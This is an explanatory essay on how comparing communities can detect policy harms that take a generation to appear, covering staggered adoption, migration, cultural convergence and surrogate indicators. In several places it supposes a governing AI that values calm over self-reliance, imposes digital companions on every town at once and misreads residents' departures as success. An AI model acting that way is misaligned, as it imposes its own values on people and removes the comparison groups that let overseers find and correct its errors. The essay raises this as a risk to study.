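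Researchers can also misuse staggered adoption. In *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021), the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the standard statistical method for policies that start at different dates produces a weighted average of many comparisons between pairs of groups, and that some of these comparisons use earlier adopters as controls for later ones. This isn't a problem if the policy's effect is immediate and then stays the same size. If the effect keeps growing, these comparisons can make a harmful policy look beneficial.

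For example, suppose a policy costs every town 1 point of civic participation in the first five years and another 3 points in the next five. Town A adopts it five years before Town B. During B's first five years with the policy, B loses 1 point and A loses 3. Using A as the control gives

(−1) − (−3) = +2 points

The policy harmed both towns, but by this calculation it produced a gain of 2 points in B. The calculation wrongly assumes that B would have suffered A's losses even without the policy.

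Newer methods avoid this by comparing each adopter only with communities that have not yet adopted. With a slow harm, researchers can also use recent adopters, as in the table, but only if they roughly know the latency. If they assume 20 years and the harm starts after 12, they will count damaged towns as healthy and underestimate the harm. People who don't expect a harm are unlikely to know its latency. Once the harm has reached its full size everywhere, the towns may look alike again, even if they adopted decades apart.

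### Who would run the experiments?

So far the number of adopters has followed a rate. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), Steven Callander and Bård Harstad asked which policies communities would choose to try if each acted in its own interest.

The model has two districts with different tastes. Each decides whether to pay for an experiment and which policy to try. If one district's experiment succeeds, the other can copy the policy, but it gains less if the policy suits only the first district's tastes. Experiments are therefore more useful when the districts try similar policies. If the districts could make a binding agreement, they would choose more similar policies.

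Independent districts do the opposite. A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why. An experiment costs 30 and has a 50 percent chance of success. Success is worth 100 to the district that designed the policy. If the policies are so similar that a copy is also worth 100, a district whose neighbour is experimenting compares

- waiting: ½ × 100 = 50
- experimenting too: (½ × 100) + (¼ × 100) − 30 = 45

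The ¼ is the chance that a district's own experiment fails and its neighbour's succeeds. Waiting is better, so one district experiments and gets 20 on average, while the other waits and gets 50 without paying anything.

Now suppose the first district chooses a policy that suits its neighbour badly, and the neighbour's policy suits the first district equally badly, so that a copied policy is worth only 60. Waiting is now worth 30 to the neighbour and experimenting is worth 35, so the neighbour runs its own trial. The first district also gets 35, up from 20. Together they get 70, but two similar experiments would have given them 90. Callander and Harstad conclude that districts make their policies too different to discourage others from relying on them.

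Their remedy is to let the districts experiment first and then have a central government choose one policy for both. Each district therefore has a reason to design a policy the other could accept, since that policy is more likely to be chosen. This competition can bring the policies closer together and encourage more experiments.

This works well if everyone knows whether an experiment succeeded by the time the central government chooses. A policy whose harms take 20 years to appear could look like a success, win the competition and become compulsory everywhere. Harmonisation would then spread the harm and also remove the comparison group. The EU Kids Act would introduce common rules much earlier than the model implies is best. The Commission proposed it nine months after the Australian law took effect, before even the one-year survey.

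The model also depends on the districts being able to recognise success. If the danger is a value error, similar experiments may all make the same mistake, and the differences that count as waste in the model become valuable. A town with very different tastes may have little that others want to copy, but it could be the only place where children still settle their own quarrels.

Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman (2009) modelled elections in centralised and decentralised democracies in *Political Decentralization and Policy Experimentation*, and found that decentralised governments usually experiment too little, contrary to what people often take from Brandeis, while central governments usually experiment too much.

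Invented numbers can illustrate both problems. Suppose a trial costs one town 30 and produces information worth 10 to each of twelve towns. The information is worth 120 in total, but the town that runs the trial gets only 10, so no town volunteers. Now suppose the trial would cost that town 150. This is more than the information is worth, but the other eleven towns would still gain 10 each, so a national politician could win their votes by imposing the trial on the twelfth.

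The quick spread of social media laws doesn't necessarily count against Cai and Treisman, because governments can adopt a policy without experimenting with it. Twenty countries that introduce similar bans, with no plan to compare them, may learn little more than five would. Waiting for a neighbour's results, which Callander and Harstad treat as a problem, would have helped here, because every country that waits is part of the comparison group.

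### Acting on the lesson

Governments had understandable reasons not to wait for results. One supporter of the Australian law is a father whose teenage son took his own life after a criminal blackmailed him on social media. A government that believes a ban would prevent such deaths will find it hard to tell parents that it is delaying the ban to keep their children as a comparison group.

The same conflict arises with any policy that looks promising. People can learn by comparing communities only while the communities differ, and copying what seems to work removes those differences. This is harmless when the early results are right, and copying good policies is the main reason to experiment. It becomes dangerous when a policy looks good for years before it does damage. Each town that copies the policy may be making a sensible choice on the available evidence, but as more towns do so, the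 federation loses its means of discovering that the evidence was incomplete. Holdout communities, deliberately kept free of the policy, could prevent this, but they would have to give up its apparent benefits.

A governing AI could make the conflict worse. Separate governments take months or years to copy one another, while an AI with authority over all twelve towns could introduce companions everywhere on the same day. If it valued calm above self-reliance, the first reports of peaceful households would give it a reason to do so, because it would judge the towns without companions to be worse off.

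## How do migration and cultural convergence distort the comparison?

A town that never adopts a policy can still stop being a fair comparison. People harmed by the policy may move there, and habits from elsewhere can spread there even if nobody moves.

### When the people who suffer leave

Suppose two communities have 100 people each, and everyone rates their own well-being at 7.0 out of ten (the figures are invented). One community adopts a policy that lowers 20 people to 4.5 and leaves the other 80 unchanged. Its average falls to 6.5, half a point below its neighbour's, so the comparison correctly shows a harm. Then the 20 people move next door, no happier or unhappier than before:

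- Community with the policy: 80 people at 7.0, for an average of 7.0
- Community without it: (100 × 7.0 + 20 × 4.5) ÷ 120 = 6.58

The harmful policy now appears to raise well-being by 0.42 points.

Part of the distortion is sorting, a difference between the people who leave and the people who stay. The first community's average recovers by half a point only because its unhappiest members have left. The rest is spillover, the policy's effects on a community that doesn't have the policy. The newcomers arrive with low well-being, which lowers the second community's average by 0.42.

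Migration can hide the harm even when only some people leave. If ten of the 20 leave, the averages are 6.72 and 6.77, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.05. Migration can also make a good policy look bad. A town with an excellent hospital may attract people who are ill and end up with worse average health than its neighbours.

### Departures as a warning

One reply is that the departures are themselves a signal, as Nozick thought. A fifth of one community left and nobody left the other, and anyone counting departures would notice the difference. This signal has an advantage for detecting value errors, because nobody has to decide in advance what to measure.

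But people also leave for jobs, for cheaper houses or to care for ageing parents, so the number of departures doesn't show whether anything is wrong, or what. The people who suffer most, especially children, may be the least able to leave. A policy that causes slow harm can also attract people before it drives anyone out. Young parents might move to the town with digital companions because its households are calm, and migration would then make the policy look successful for the 20 years it took the first children with companions to grow up.

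A governing AI might also mistake the departures for a success. If it values calm and the most discontented residents leave, the town's average level of calm really does rise.

### Following people by where they came from

A better fix is to group people by where they lived when the policy began, not where they live now. Medical researchers do something similar in an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps patients in their original group even if they stop taking the drug. In the example, people who started in the first community average 6.5 and those who started in the second average 7.0, so the comparison again shows the half-point harm.

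This works only if researchers can find the people who moved. If they lose touch with all 20, the remaining 80 average 7.0 and the comparison again shows no harm. It also doesn't correct for effects on the host community. If the 20 unhappy newcomers lower the well-being of each of the second community's original members by 0.2, the measured harm shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. Researchers would need to compare against a third community that had taken in nobody.

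Suppose instead that the 20 people partly recover after moving, from 4.5 to 6.0. People from the first community then average 6.8, and the measured harm is only 0.2. That figure is correct for them, but it includes the benefit of having somewhere to escape to, so it badly underestimates the harm the policy would do if every community adopted it.

The problem grows the longer a harm takes to appear. If 5 percent of the original residents still in a town leave for good each year, only about 36 percent remain after 20 years. If the harm affects only people who live under the policy for all 20 years, the average effect across all the original residents is about a third of the effect on those who stayed.

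Migrants' children make the records harder to interpret. A woman who never learned to settle a quarrel because she grew up with a digital companion might move to a town without them and have a son there. The policy affects him too, because she can't teach him how to settle one, but a register of birthplaces puts him in the comparison group.

### Hanson on merging cultures

Habits also spread through schools, films and professional training, and records of where people came from can't correct for that. Robin Hanson thinks this kind of cultural mixing has already removed most of the variety that mattered.

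In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson estimates that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. Villagers lived close to starvation, so a village that adopted a harmful custom was likely to shrink or be absorbed by its neighbours. Over the next two centuries, governments merged these villages into one or two hundred national cultures, often by force. He thinks the world's elites have formed a single culture of their own over the last century.

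Hanson argues that cultures stay on course only if there are many of them, if bad ones fail, and if neither the cultures nor the world around them changes too fast. He thinks all these conditions have worsened. Few cultures remain, and wealth, medicine and peace keep them alive whatever they do. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, where it once took about a thousand, and reformers now change customs deliberately. He calls the result cultural drift, meaning change that no selection corrects. The main selection pressure left is the difference in birth rates between groups, which takes centuries to have much effect. Even when selection was stronger, it probably needed centuries to spread a single good custom.

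He is concerned with the scale at which people are allowed to differ, and doesn't claim that everything has become the same. Anyone can choose their own music, but a country that wants to permit the sale of organs faces pressure from the rest of the world. Iran is the only country that permits it.

Most of his evidence is examples like this one, several of them from The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*. When Covid appeared, he says, public health experts gave their usual advice, elites around the world discussed it, and within a month or two nearly every country had switched to the same new plan. He thinks regulators converge because they attend the same universities and conferences. He also says that many people he knew expected China to press ahead with genetic engineering, but that it has allowed only some research, not widespread use.

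Hanson's most useful example is the Mormons, who in 1900 had distinctive customs and unusually large families. Their church then chose to integrate with the rest of the United States. Hanson says their birth rate is now falling as fast as everyone else's, with a lag of about 20 years. He concludes that a group stays different only if it is insular. This is a problem for comparing communities, because the freedom to move protects people from a bad policy, but contact between towns reduces the differences that would show the policy was bad.

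### Objections to Hanson

Jim Rutt, the host of that programme, objected that Islamic countries and China still differ greatly from the West on matters such as gender roles or the place of religion. Hanson replied that many such differences exist but most important practices have converged, and that other countries press hard to end the remaining differences. When the interviewer in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* pointed out that religious and conservative people have more children, Hanson answered that even ten distinct cultures would be far fewer than hundreds of thousands. He admits that the exact number depends on which differences one counts.

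Another criticism is that it's unclear why drift would be bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that selection would be working normally if the Amish, a religious group with very large families, replaced today's dominant culture. Hanson replied in the comments that people who value things about their culture should want to prevent its replacement, and that the fall of such a global culture would probably do widespread damage.

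Hanson also predicts that falling birth rates will eventually stop innovation. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, his interviewer considers this the weakest part of the case and quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped estimate the speed of selection between New Guinea clans. They think universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics.

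This matters little for the comparison of communities. Hanson judges a culture by whether it lasts, and a culture could last for thousands of years with values that most people would reject if they saw the alternatives. Only his factual claim that societies have become more alike is relevant to the safeguard, and that claim has been tested more directly.

### Evidence that values are moving apart

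*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) uses surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions about values, it measures how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread widened over time for 27 of the questions, whereas convergence should have narrowed it.

The spread grew most on questions about individual freedom. It rose by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. When the surveys first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest surveys, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did.

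In *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, the psychologist Thomas Talhelm describes a similar pattern he found within China. Rice farming needed more cooperation than wheat farming, so he expected people in the rice-growing south to live in more collectivist ways, for example with more relatives under one roof. In the 1990 census, the link between rice farming and these ways of living was weak and not statistically significant. By 2020 it was stronger and significant, although most Chinese workers had left farming. Talhelm suggests that money lets people act on values they already have, so regional differences can grow as people get richer.

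These are serious objections to the simple claim that cultures are converging, because divorce and the upbringing of children are deep customs of the kind Hanson cares about. But they don't refute him, because the surveys began in 1981, long after governments had merged the peasant cultures, and they measure what ordinary people think, whereas his examples mostly concern what elites permit. Most of the widening that Jackson and Medvedev found also came before the latest waves of the survey. Talhelm himself accepts that modernising countries tend to move similarly towards more divorce and fewer births.

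Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries in the same region have become more alike while the world as a whole has diverged. This may be the most important finding for comparing communities, because neighbours usually make the best comparison groups, since they share so much else. If they converge, the remaining contrasts are between places like Australia and Pakistan, which differ in so many ways that researchers would struggle to tell which difference caused a given outcome.

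### A feedback loop between people and AI

AI could make people more alike without any government or elite intending it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn people's beliefs from data and repeat them to other people, who grow more confident in them. The next model then learns from these more confident people. Over time, a false belief could become dominant and hard to dislodge.

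This can happen in a mathematical model where a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at every step, so people who relied only on their own measurements would eventually get it right. But they also report their current estimate and their confidence in it to the AI. The AI combines the reports and sends the result back, and each person treats it as independent information. Since the result already includes their own earlier report, they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident reports.

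The outcome depends on a single quantity:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Here *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI. A trust of 0 means ignoring a report, and a trust of 1 means giving it as much weight as one's own belief. Each time old evidence travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by this quantity. After 50 round trips at 0.9, the weight falls to about half a percent of the original, and the group finds the right answer. At 1.1, the weight grows about 117-fold over the same number of trips. The weight of the earliest measurements has the longest time to grow, so their errors largely determine the final answer, and later measurements can't correct it.

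Qiu and colleagues prove that above a value of 1, the group's belief has zero probability of settling on the truth. A group of 100 people crosses this threshold if both levels of trust are a little above 0.1, so it can happen even when people trust the AI only slightly.

The formula implies that sharing one AI could lead a federation's towns to a false answer they would have avoided with separate AIs. Suppose each of twelve towns has 100 people and its own AI, and both levels of trust are 0.05. The quantity is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, and every town finds the truth. If all 1,200 people share one AI and trust stays the same, the quantity is 3, and they all settle on the same false answer. But trust might fall, because people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, as Qiu and colleagues note. If the AI gave each person a twelfth as much weight, the quantity would still be 0.25.

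Separate AIs have another advantage even above the threshold. Twelve isolated towns would probably settle on different wrong answers, and their disagreement would show that most of them were mistaken. People who shared one AI would agree with one another and see no reason to worry.

The model leaves out much that could break the loop. People in it never talk to each other or realise that the AI is learning from them, and the AI cannot check their beliefs against outside evidence. The model also concerns a number that everyone can measure. People who disagree about whether calm matters more than self-reliance have no such measurement, so the theorem applies to value errors only by analogy.

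### What the simulations and conversations showed

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. One of the four topics was whether population decline would be good for future generations. In every round, another copy of the model, which the others treated as an expert, read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the 100 copies updated their opinions. After 200 rounds, a wide range of opinions had narrowed to nearly a single opinion. On a scale where 0 and 1 are opposite positions, the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics.

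This shows that language models can produce such a loop, but it is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the copies to consult the expert and specified how much to trust it, and the copies received no new facts that contradicted the group. Copies of one model may also agree more easily than 100 different people would.

For evidence about real users, the team used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest. They arranged these in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches, and looked especially at the 2.5 percent most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

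Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch containing each pair of concepts. Diversity is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair has 1,000 concepts.

Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model, because most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could study. Other measures gave unclear results for one of the three. Among the most active 1 percent of users, diversity declined after updates on all six measures, but only two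 of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on more recent human data, and it may attract different questions. The study also covers only three switches on one website, and the models were much weaker than today's. Most importantly, people can write about a narrower range of subjects without changing their beliefs. The study gives a reason to look for the loop in better data, ideally with experiments that randomly vary what chatbots tell people, but it doesn't show that anyone's values have become locked in.

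### Is there still a baseline without AI?

If people everywhere already ask similar chatbots for advice, a town that refuses a particular AI policy is still influenced by AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno raise a version of this problem in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026). They use "delegation" to mean acting on an AI's recommendation in an important decision with little checking or independent thought, which goes beyond asking it for information.

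AI developers worry that models get worse when they learn from text that other models wrote. They can respond by keeping old data or paying people to write new text. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that these steps keep the data clean but can't make people's behaviour independent of AI again, and they question whether an "authentic, AI-free human baseline" still exists to sample. Someone who has spent years following a chatbot's advice may still reflect that advice in what they write without AI.

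Their paper contains no new data, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence. Most existing studies ask people whether they use AI or would be willing to, and don't observe what they do with its advice. Words that chatbots favour have become more common in academic writing and podcasts, but borrowing a chatbot's word is very different from letting it make a decision. They also cite experiments in which AI improved individuals' writing or ideas but made different people's work more alike.

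So the baseline has probably not vanished everywhere, though it may be getting harder to find. Researchers could still use records from before chatbots became common, but people then differed from people today in many other ways. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't think uniformity is inevitable. People may ask different questions, distrust the answers or use models from different cultures, and AI can show someone an option that nobody around them would have suggested.

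### One error everywhere

A governing AI with authority over every town would remove most of these sources of variety. Suppose its values cost each town some self-reliance, and each town also has policies of its own. When researchers compare two towns, A and B, the shared loss cancels, as it did for the towns with different brands of companion:

(shared loss + effect of A's policies) − (shared loss + effect of B's policies) = effect of A's policies − effect of B's policies

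The result is the same whether the shared loss is 1 point or 50. The towns could have different schools, courts and festivals, and careful researchers could rank them correctly by how well their people run their own affairs. But the top-ranked town would share the error, and the others would learn nothing about it by copying that town. Variety helps only if the towns differ in what the AI gets wrong, and people who don't know about the error can't easily check whether they do.

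Replacing many AIs with one better AI can therefore make mistakes harder to find. Suppose each of twelve towns has its own AI with an independent 10 percent chance of making a particular value error. The chance that all twelve make it is one in a trillion, so a comparison group almost certainly exists. If the towns instead share one AI with a 5 percent chance of the error, each town is safer, but there is a 5 percent chance that every town has the error and none can serve as a comparison. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a related risk, algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on the same algorithm and society as a whole does worse, even though the algorithm makes each decision, taken alone, more accurate.

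Separate AIs might help less than this arithmetic implies, because companies may train them on similar data in similar ways. If there is a 5 percent chance that their common training gives them all the same error, adding more towns can't reduce the risk of a shared error below 5 percent. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose testing this by giving many models the same moral and practical dilemmas and checking whether similarly trained models give similar advice, even if they word it differently.

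Researchers might still notice a shared error by comparing each town with its own past, but they would have to separate the AI's influence from everything else that had changed. If one town lost 10 points of civic participation and similar towns lost 3, researchers would usually subtract the 3 points as ordinary decline. But if the same AI had caused the decline in all of the towns, this would remove the shared harm that people most needed to see.

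## Can early indicators stand in for outcomes that take a generation?

Comparing communities would be much easier if researchers could predict after two years the digital companions' effects after twenty. The other towns would only briefly have to stay free of companions, few people would have moved, and the point of no return would still be more than two decades away. A leading indicator, which statisticians call a surrogate, is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. Doctors rely on one when they treat high blood pressure without waiting to see who has a stroke.

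### How the surrogate index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting a policy's long-run effect from its early effects, using data on people whose long-run outcomes are already known. This is better than the crudest method, which assumes that the early effect will last.

Suppose the question is how a policy for children will affect their well-being at 50. Researchers start with records of people who reported their well-being both at 15 and at 50. From these they work out h(*s*), the average well-being at 50 of people whose early measurements were *s*. If people who scored 7 out of ten at 15 later averaged 6.8, then h(7) = 6.8. The researchers then measure 15-year-olds with and without the new policy, look up h(*s*) for each of them, and subtract:

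predicted effect at 50 = (average h(*s*) with the policy) − (average h(*s*) without it)

Nobody in this calculation has both lived under the policy and turned 50.

The prediction is right only if the two groups of 15-year-olds were alike to begin with, as random assignment would ensure on average, and if two further assumptions, surrogacy and comparability, hold. Surrogacy means that the policy affects the long-run outcome only through the early measurements, so once researchers know a teenager's measurements, knowing whether she lived under the policy should not improve their guess about her life at 50. Comparability means that the same early measurements lead, on average, to the same long-run outcome in the old records as in the new study. Athey and colleagues prove that nobody can test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because the new study lacks the long-run outcome and the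 old records don't show who lived under the policy.

Surrogacy is easier to believe with many early measurements. Schooling may raise later wages through mathematics, language and social skills, so a mathematics test alone would miss much of its effect. More measurements also help when each one is imprecise. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show that noise makes the predicted effect too small. In a simple case, where *k* equally noisy measurements all reflect one underlying quality, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

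*k* ÷ (*k* + noise ÷ signal)

Here "signal" is how much the quality itself varies between people, and "noise" is how much random error each measurement adds. If the two are equal, one measurement recovers half of the effect and nine recover 90 percent.

### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group and followed them for nine years. In Riverside county, which had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, GAIN raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

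Athey and colleagues tested whether early data could have predicted this. They set aside Riverside's later results and estimated h(*s*) from 13,725 people in three other counties, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The early data were quarterly employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares the index with the crude method of assuming that the early effect lasts.

| Quarters of data | Prediction if the early effect lasts (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
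|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, with a standard error of only 0.6. The crude method gave an estimate nearly twice the true effect because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, which raised employment early on, but the gain later faded.

This result is impressive, but the problem was fairly easy. The outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, so the researchers had already observed a sixth of it. Having a job in month 18 is also much more like having a job in year nine than a calm childhood is like being able to run a town council.

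The accuracy also depended on the assumptions, which Athey and colleagues could check against the nine-year results. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability did fail, since people in Riverside fared slightly differently from people elsewhere with the same early measurements, but the difference of about one percentage point was too small to spoil the prediction. When they dropped the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. When they dropped comparability instead, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. In either case, the early data could not show whether the programme helped or hurt.

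Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies. This is feasible for job training, because governments have run many training programmes and waited for the results, but no such library exists for policies by which an AI changed how a generation grew up.

### A precise prediction in the wrong direction

Suppose a policy raises well-being at 15 by 0.5 points out of ten (the figures are invented). In past data, each extra point at 15 went with 0.6 extra points at 50, so the index predicts a long-run gain of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points. But the policy also keeps children from learning a skill that nobody measured, and its absence costs them 0.8 points at 50. The true effect is

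0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 points

A bigger study would only make the researchers more certain of the 0.3.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) describes three ways the assumptions can fail. One is that a hidden factor may influence both who gets the policy and how they fare later. Another is that a hidden factor may influence both the early measurement and the later outcome. For example, patient parents might make their children happier at 15 and at 50. Part of the 0.6 would then reflect the parents, and a policy that made teenagers happier in some other way would help them less in later life than predicted. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding can occur when short-term engagement rises and long-term retention falls, even if the early measurements capture every route by which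 the policy works.

Hung and Chen's method can correct for hidden factors if researchers have other measurements that reflect them. For example, test scores from before a training programme can reflect ability. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the experimental results where the standard index was biased.

The remaining kind of failure is an effect that bypasses the early measurements altogether, as with the skill that nobody measured. Hung and Chen's method can't correct for such an effect, and they have to assume there isn't one. No statistical method could estimate it from these data, because no dataset contains both the policy and the long-run outcome.

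Researchers can still calculate how large the missing effect would have to be to cancel the predicted gain of 0.3 points. If unmeasured routes could add or subtract at most *c* points, the true effect lies between 0.3 − *c* and 0.3 + *c*, so it is certain to be a gain only if *c* is less than 0.3. Whoever chooses *c* has to rely on an understanding of how the policy works, and a governing AI that saw no value in the lost skill would have little reason to set it high.

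### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the indicator but harms the outcome that people care about. The best-known case involved encainide and flecainide, two drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives.

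The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987 to check this. It compared the drugs with a placebo in people who had recently had a heart attack and whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 percent). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, compared with 16 on a placebo.

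Every patient on the drugs had therefore done well on the indicator. But the drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, and counting extra beats before the trial didn't reveal this. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) reports that thousands of people had died from the mistake by the time researchers discovered it. Still, the harm showed up within months of the trial's start, and the investigators stopped giving patients these two drugs in April 1989. If the extra deaths had come 30 years later, researchers would have had only the counts of extra beats to judge the drugs by for a generation.

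Early indicators often predict later outcomes. American regulators approved the leukaemia drug imatinib early because of its effect on patients' blood, and later studies confirmed that patients lived longer. They also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) points out that two large trials had by then given conflicting results on whether it helped patients. The manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

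### Estimating the risk of a reversal

Statisticians have recently tried to quantify this danger. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) start from one earlier study that measured both the indicator and the outcome. They simulate many ways the relation between the two could differ in a new study and count how often the treatment is harmful. If small changes can reverse the effect, the indicator is a poor guide. Hsiao and Parast extended the method to several earlier studies, so that researchers can estimate how much the relation varies instead of guessing.

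As a simplified example, suppose researchers used well-being at age 15 to predict the effects of earlier policies, and their errors followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A new policy with a predicted gain of 0.3 points would then have about a 7 percent chance of being harmful. If the standard deviation were 0.4 points, the chance would be about 23 percent.

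Researchers can also calculate how large an early gain must be to make harm unlikely. With errors of 0.2, keeping the chance of harm below 5 percent requires a predicted gain of 0.33 points at age 50, which corresponds to a gain of 0.55 at age 15. The policy in the example raised well-being by 0.5, so it would narrowly miss this threshold.

These calculations would be useful to a federation that had tracked many similar policies for 35 years. Without those records, someone has to guess how much the relation between early indicators and later outcomes might shift. A guess based on ordinary policies could be far too low for a policy that changes how children learn to deal with each other.

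Liu and colleagues offer a more cautious method. It uses the real outcome as a benchmark and relies on the indicators only where they appear to make the estimate more accurate. But it needs the real outcome for at least some people in the study, so estimating effects on well-being at 50 means waiting until some of the children reach 50.

### What technology companies have learned

Online platforms face a smaller version of this problem thousands of times a year. They show a new feature to a random group of users, usually for a few days to a few months, and then have to guess its longer-term effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded at a day-long workshop.

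The experts mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 95 percent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a feature would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The experts also thought an elaborate index is often no better than the short-run version of the outcome itself. This seems to contradict the GAIN results, but the platforms mainly wanted to know whether to launch a feature, not how large its effect would be. In Riverside, the crude method's estimate also had the right sign from the first quarter.

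The exceptions are more worrying for a governing AI, because several of them involve features that people like at first and later tire of. Facebook weakened its content quality controls, including its clickbait filter, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube made the opposite change and showed people fewer "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

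Reversals may also be more common than the experts think. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence about them. Companies usually stop an experiment early if the results are obviously bad, so they know less about how the effects of bad features develop over time. Most of their long-run experiments last months, not decades. They also mainly measure activity and revenue, so a feature that kept people on the site but made their lives worse wouldn't count as a reversal.

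More direct evidence about the index's assumptions comes from 196 experiments at the food delivery company DoorDash. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail there. They propose predicting the effect on day 55 from the effects seen in the first 20 days of similar past experiments. This avoids the surrogacy assumption, but it requires many completed experiments. DoorDash can accumulate them in a few years. If each experiment took 35 years, even a federation that started dozens of them today would have to wait until the 2060s to use them.

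Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Even checking an early indicator requires one, because nobody can know whether the indicator predicts long-term outcomes until someone has observed them.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists look for another kind of early sign, called critical slowing down, which doesn't require records of how earlier cases turned out. Some lakes and fisheries absorb pressure for years and then change abruptly. As certain kinds of tipping point approach, the forces that return the system to normal weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small shocks.

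Suppose a bad harvest adds 10 disputes to a town's monthly total, and a share *a* of the excess carries over from each month to the next. After three months, about one extra dispute remains if *a* is 0.5, and about seven remain if *a* is 0.9. When small shocks keep arriving, slow recovery lets their effects pile up, so the monthly figures vary more. Their variance is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − *a*²), which is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. Researchers can therefore look for rising variance, or for months that increasingly resemble the month before, without waiting for a large shock.

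The effect occurs in at least some living systems. In an experiment published in 2011, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the first lake's food web had finished changing. Laboratory populations of yeast also recover more slowly as they approach collapse.

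Records from outside the laboratory are much less encouraging. In 2016, Sarah Burthe and colleagues examined 126 long-term records of plants and animals in lakes and seas. When they used rising variance as the warning signal, a warning was followed by an abrupt change in only 16 of 170 cases. About 90 cases were false alarms, and about 65 were abrupt changes without a warning. So roughly one warning in seven was correct, and only about one abrupt change in five came after a warning.

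Studying past collapses can make early warning signs look more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that researchers who select systems because they collapsed will often find apparent warnings even when the collapse was due to chance. A single large shock can also make a system collapse without any earlier slowdown in its recovery from small disturbances.

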